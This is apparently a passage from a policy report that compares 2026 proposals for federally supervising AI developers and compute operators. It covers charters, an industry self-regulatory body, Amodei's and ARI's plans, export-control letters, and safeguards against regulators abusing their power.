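The National AI Charter Act borrows more openly from banking than any other plan. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released it in October, so far only as a framework for a bill. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would charter the smaller ones. Each charter would need reapproval every ten years.

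The conditions go far beyond safety. A company would have to put a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate on its board, and bargain with its workers' union. Its executives would have to certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was following the rules. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities and would need federal approval before release. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Chartered companies could not run search engines or social networks, or own banks, retailers or drug companies.

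Jayapal's framework would also let companies own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Jayapal wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would presumably all have to break up. This would help a supervisor because developers could no longer train models on their own clusters, so a separate company would always have records of the training run. But the framework does not define "AI company", so infrastructure companies might not need a charter. The government would then hardly examine the data centers, even though it would examine developers closely.

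In return, a company would get permission to stay in business. Jayapal wrote in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) that the government would shut down companies that refused or broke the terms. State laws would still apply. In the inequality, the benefit B is close to zero, and the government relies entirely on making the outside option O worse, as Congress did with the 1865 tax on state bank notes. The charter might gain some value later if only a few companies could get one, because they would have fewer competitors.

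Requiring Congress to approve each large company is an older idea than the national bank charter. In the early nineteenth century, state legislatures chartered banks one at a time, and in New York the party in power used charters to reward its supporters. New York gave up the practice in 1838, and the national banking law of 1863 let any group of investors apply if they met the conditions. The Second Bank of the United States depended on Congress for its charter, which expired in 1836 after President Andrew Jackson vetoed a renewal. An AI company that needed a vote every ten years would have good reason to please legislators on matters unrelated to safety.

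Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) gives a political argument for asking for so much at once. It attributes past failures to narrow bills about privacy, children or workers, which let lobbyists divide the people who wanted change and stall each bill separately. A broad bill might unite those people, but it would also unite the opposition, since a cloud company that might accept examiners would still fight a law that broke it up.

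### An industry body, with compute operators paying

Others want the industry to help regulate itself. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA.

The idea spread quickly in 2026. In July Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for frontier AI and wanted it working before the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for such a body, which would report to the SEC. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) recounts this history and gives the most detailed design. No such body seems to exist as of early December.

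Under Thomas's plan, every developer with a model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train would have to follow the body's rules. American developers would elect some of its governors, but independent governors would outnumber the governors they elect by two or three. The body's staff would audit developers and test their models, including those used only internally. A government agency would have to approve each rule. The agency could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the body's response was inadequate.

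In return, developers would help write the rules and could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. They would also deal with expert staff, because the body could pay engineers about $1 million a year. Thomas doubts Congress would ever allow that salary for civil servants.

Thomas would fund the body through a levy on compute operators ("compute providers"), who would pass the cost on to their customers. In an invented example, if the body cost $300 million a year and the levy applied to $300 billion of spending on computing power, the rate would be 0.1 percent. A developer that rented $10 billion of computing power would pay up to $10 million more. Thomas likes the levy because it would also cover foreign and open-weight models running on American machines, and because no single developer could threaten the body's budget.

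Banks pay for their own examiners, while under this plan operators would pay to have their customers examined and would have no vote on the rules. Operators might not mind, as long as every competitor paid the same rate. But Congress would also have to apply the levy to developers that use their own clusters, or those developers would have a small cost advantage over developers that rent. The plan also gives operators some work to do, because a cloud company could not offer a closed foreign model to American customers until the body had certified it.

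Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warns that a self-regulatory body for AI could lock in a system that benefits a few existing companies and their investors at the public's expense. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) would allow self-regulation only a narrow role under public oversight. The history of stockbroking gives him some support. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police its members properly and had let big dealers influence it too much. Those dealers had avoided certain price quotes, which made trading more expensive for customers. The reforms that followed gave outsiders a much larger share of the board.

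Thomas's proposed independent majority builds on that experience. He would also require each new independent governor to win majorities among both the industry governors and the independent ones. This would keep out governors the industry can't respect, but it would also let the industry governors veto the people meant to oversee the industry.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about the opposite problem. It describes how the SEC gradually took over more of the self-regulators' work by reviewing their decisions and pressuring them informally, so that the federal government increasingly determined the rules. Cato accepts that some of this was justified. Given this history, joining a private body would not guarantee that a compute operator stays privately regulated.

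### Amodei's plan and the cost of compliance

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for federal legislation on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a plan in which a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or a release. Amodei writes, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

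That sentence points to a benefit that the plan does give developers. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, but if the law slows everyone, it loses much less. Compute operators are in a similar position when they check customers. An operator that turns away a suspicious customer loses the business, and a less careful operator may take it. Requiring all operators to check customers would protect the careful ones, and would cost the government nothing beyond enforcement.

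David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many small companies that customize models cannot. Fixed costs are a larger burden for smaller developers. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, it would add 0.1 percent to the costs of one that spends $10 billion a year on training and 10 percent to the costs of one that spends $100 million.

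But a law can exempt small developers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, covers only developers that have used at least 10²⁶ calculations on one model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Most of the small custom models that Sacks wants to protect would fall outside it. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify, so the exemption would leave out some of the models that concern advocates.

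ARI's blueprint also comes closest of these plans to the methods of bank supervision. A team of government examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks, would check whether each developer followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research. Their one modest benefit would be that complying with the federal rules also satisfied any state requirement that was equally strict or weaker.

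| Plan | What it asks of compute operators | What it gives in return |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Charter Act | Separation from AI systems, and perhaps a charter | Permission to operate |
| Thomas's industry body | A levy, and blocking uncertified foreign models | Nothing specific to operators; developers help write the rules |
| Amodei's outline | Nothing specific | Developers know that competitors must slow down too |
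| ARI's blueprint | Nothing, unless they are also frontier developers | Covered developers satisfy weaker state rules automatically |

Google and Meta could come under all four plans because they develop models. CoreWeave, which mainly rents out chips, would pay Thomas's levy and might need Jayapal's charter, but examiners under Amodei's or ARI's plan would have no reason to visit it.

### Cooperation without a statute

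While Congress waited, the executive branch obtained cooperation from AI developers without a new law, beginning with a voluntary program. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that President Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders.

The version Trump signed on June 2 called for a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order stated that nothing in the section on this framework authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

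Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without a public rulemaking. The letter covered Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off access to both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones.

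On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

The Commerce Department first let a few American cybersecurity firms use Mythos, and within weeks it lifted the controls on both models. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, deal with them proactively and cooperate with the government. So both companies gave the government much of what a supervisor would want, but they received no privilege in return, only the freedom to sell their products again.

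The government had a serious security case for acting. In April Anthropic itself announced that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. DW reported that the government then found potential vulnerabilities that could let people misuse the models. Once a dangerous model is in public use, delay gives attackers more time with it, and a letter takes effect much sooner than a statute. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which attacks the government's conduct, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

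The Center objects that these steps have become "de facto licensing", despite what the June order claimed. It says the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, all without authority from Congress. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but refused to publish it.

The secrecy is the most convincing part of the complaint. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out soon after the models went offline that the government had not published its directive to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to do so, according to S&P Global (2026). OpenAI could not look up how to avoid the same treatment, so it could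 only ask officials and do as they suggested.

The June episode had the discretion of bank supervision without most of the routine around it, such as written findings and a published handbook.

Officials could probably use the same method on a compute operator that was buying chips for overseas sites. They could tell it that a shipment needed a license, then ask for inspections before granting one. The method would be harder to use on an operator that built only in the United States. In both cases, the operator would cooperate only as long as officials chose to keep asking.

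In September the administration turned to a voluntary agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest compute operators, did not sign. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Earlier that month, Sacks had argued that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that public fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

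The political scientist David Karpf doubts that arrangements like these can work. Amodei had compared Anthropic's outside evaluators to bank examiners, and Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank examiners have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

### Would companies resist less if they got something?

The main political argument for a bargain is that a company with something to lose will defend the system, or at least not spend money trying to destroy it. The eight payment and clearing utilities fit this argument, since none has fought its designation the way MetLife did. But companies that receive a privilege tend to defend the privilege itself, and they may be quite happy to lose the supervision. Banks fit the argument only in part, because their trade groups defended the limits on master accounts but praised the new limits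 on examiners.

A benefit also needs political support, and this is a bad time to ask voters to reward AI companies. In late September, Basu described leaked plans that could value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, and reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The compute operators that rent chips to them include some of the richest companies in the world. A legislator who voted to give those companies a tax break or a shield from lawsuits would have to explain why they needed it. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that the leaders of AI companies were becoming a political liability in Washington, so their support for a bill may not help it much.

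The bargain could also entrench the largest operators, since a benefit such as easier chip exports would favor them. Thomas admits that companies already in the body he proposes would want to set the membership threshold to suit themselves. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. A bargain makes this problem worse because the government has to ask the companies what they want.

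The alternative is to impose the duty and rely on public support, which seems widespread. According to a figure cited in Lawfare, 80 percent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows down. Scandals and disasters have also pushed Congress to act. It passed the Meat Inspection Act in 1906, soon after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted the public, and a strict coal mine safety law in 1969, the year after an explosion killed 78 miners in West Virginia. Inspectors still work in slaughterhouses and mines, so supervision can continue long after the public anger that led to it has faded.

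The largest meatpackers came to accept federal inspection, which could help them win back customers, and they persuaded Congress to pay for the inspectors instead of charging the plants. Public funding for examiners may be the most realistic kind of benefit for compute operators too, because it would cost taxpayers very little compared with a tax break on chips and would be hard to call a handout.

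Public anger over data centers is less useful for winning support for supervision than the polling suggests. The people who voted against data centers in November's ballot measures were not worried about stolen model weights, and might prefer a law that stopped construction. A politician who wanted examiners would probably have to include them in a bill about something voters could see, or wait for a theft or an attack that clearly involved a data center.

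The main dangers of imposing duties outright are that companies may leave, sue, or get the law repealed. Operators can hardly move a finished data center, but they could build their next cluster in Canada or Britain, where American chips need no export license. Since operators replace their chips every few years, an unpopular law could drive away a good deal of computing power within a decade. Congress could reduce this risk by also covering American companies' foreign sites, if the host countries allowed inspections. It could guard against lawsuits more easily, by setting a clear threshold in the statute and giving companies a chance to object before any fine begins.

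Repeal is less likely than slow neglect. The obstacles to passing a law also make it hard to repeal, as the opponents of Title VIII found. But Gould and Van Loo argue that statutes tend to lose their effect over time even without repeal, because industries change and the old rules fit them less well.

Much therefore depends on what happens if Congress does nothing. ARI's whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so companies that disliked examiners would only have to block the renewal vote to get rid of them. Jayapal's charters would presumably lapse after ten years without reapproval, so the companies would need the vote to pass. A bargain could use a milder version of Jayapal's expiry rule, in which an operator's benefit expired every few years unless renewed, but the duty to accept examiners did not expire. Delay would then hurt the operator and leave the examiners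 in place.

A statutory duty with a small benefit attached looks easier to pass and keep than a large bargain. It would give operators less reason to fight and their opponents less to attack, though it wouldn't win the operators over.

### What else could officials ask for?

A government that can withdraw a benefit can threaten to do so for purposes unrelated to supervision. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) shows how this can happen and how the law limits it. Maria Vullo was New York's top financial regulator in 2018, when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. After the shooting, she met with executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Her department was investigating insurance that Lloyd's underwrote for members of the National Rifle Association (NRA), some of which broke state law. According to the NRA, Vullo told the executives that she was less interested in pursuing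 Lloyd's violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could sue because its allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Regulators may criticize a group and punish real violations, but they may not use their power over one company to punish or suppress someone else's views.

Compute operators would be an obvious target for the same kind of pressure, since they decide who can use their machines. An official could hint that an examination would go better if a cloud company dropped a news site or an AI developer whose chief executive had criticized the president. Under *Vullo*, the customer could sue the official.

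It might never find out, however. Examiners and companies talk in private, and the cloud company would have little reason to complain if losing one customer cost less than losing its benefit. Lloyd's, for example, did not sue Vullo. The NRA's victory was also of limited use, because a federal appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from the claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. The decision will make it harder for later officials to use that defense.

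*Vullo* also protects only speech. If officials let an operator keep its status only if it invested in a favored project or bought a particular company's chips, the operator would need another legal argument. The Center for American Progress imagines several ways officials could abuse power over model releases. They could give only one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center also points to a real dispute with Anthropic over the terms of a defense contract, after which the administration tried to label the company a "supply chain risk".

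For most of the last century, Congress partly addressed this problem by putting regulators under commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming she had done anything wrong. Thomas concludes from the resulting ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. A new commission for compute operators would have no more formal independence than the Commerce Department.

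The Federal Reserve may be an exception. In a preliminary order in 2025, the Supreme Court called it "uniquely structured" and distinguished it from other agencies. But an AI supervisor that copied the Federal Reserve's examination teams, as ARI proposes, would not gain the Fed's protection from the president.

Pressure on a supervisor can also be informal. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked staff at the Commerce Department's center for AI testing to report informally to a White House office. This appears to be the center, since renamed, that Thomas wanted to turn into the supervising agency.

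Thomas would look for independence in the private body instead. Its governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. But courts limit how much power a private board can hold. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. So the most important decisions would still reach a government agency, and the president could dismiss its leaders.

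Political risk makes a benefit less valuable, which weakens the incentive to behave well to keep it. In the earlier bank example, a charter worth $150 million was enough to stop managers from hiding a problem to save $12 million. Suppose a compute operator's status also earns it an extra $15 million a year, but it sees a 10 percent chance each year of losing the status after a political quarrel. Adding that risk to the 10 percent discount rate gives 20 percent, and $15 million divided by 20 percent makes the status worth only about $75 million. With the same 10 percent chance of getting caught, the operator's expected loss from hiding the problem would be $7.5 million, less than the $12 million saved, so it would profit from hiding the problem and might do better to spend its money on lobbyists.

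### Limits on the supervisor's power

The proposed safeguards mostly concern emergency orders. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision.

ARI's more precise terms would allow only senior officials named in the statute to issue an emergency order. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To extend it, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was already happening or imminent. The order would also lapse if the court took too long to rule.

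Seventy-two hours is reasonable for a model that might be helping people attack hospitals, but shutting down a whole data center for that long would cost too much. The one-gigawatt site in the earlier example earns about $1.4 million an hour, so it would lose about $100 million before the government had to justify the order to a judge. An order against a compute operator ought to be narrower, and could stop one customer's training run or require the operator to preserve its records.

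Thomas's safeguards cover everyday rulemaking. The government agency could change the private body's rules only on subjects listed in the statute. It would have to take public comments when it demanded a new rule and give reasons for its decisions, and the body could challenge the agency in court. Upper and lower limits on the levy would stop officials from underfunding the body or letting it grow without control.

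These plans offer operators little benefit, so they include little about how to withdraw it. If Congress chose a bargain, it would have to set rules for withdrawal. It could allow withdrawal only on listed grounds, such as refusing an examination or failing to fix a serious security problem, and require officials to give operators written reasons and time to respond. It could also ban examiners from discussing which lawful customers an operator should serve, and require them to record every request they make.

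An inspector general would need to read those records because the public could not. Some would describe weaknesses that a thief could use, and others would name customers. The government could meet the Center's demand for disclosure more easily for its rules and final orders than for the conversations in between, where Vullo allegedly made her offer.
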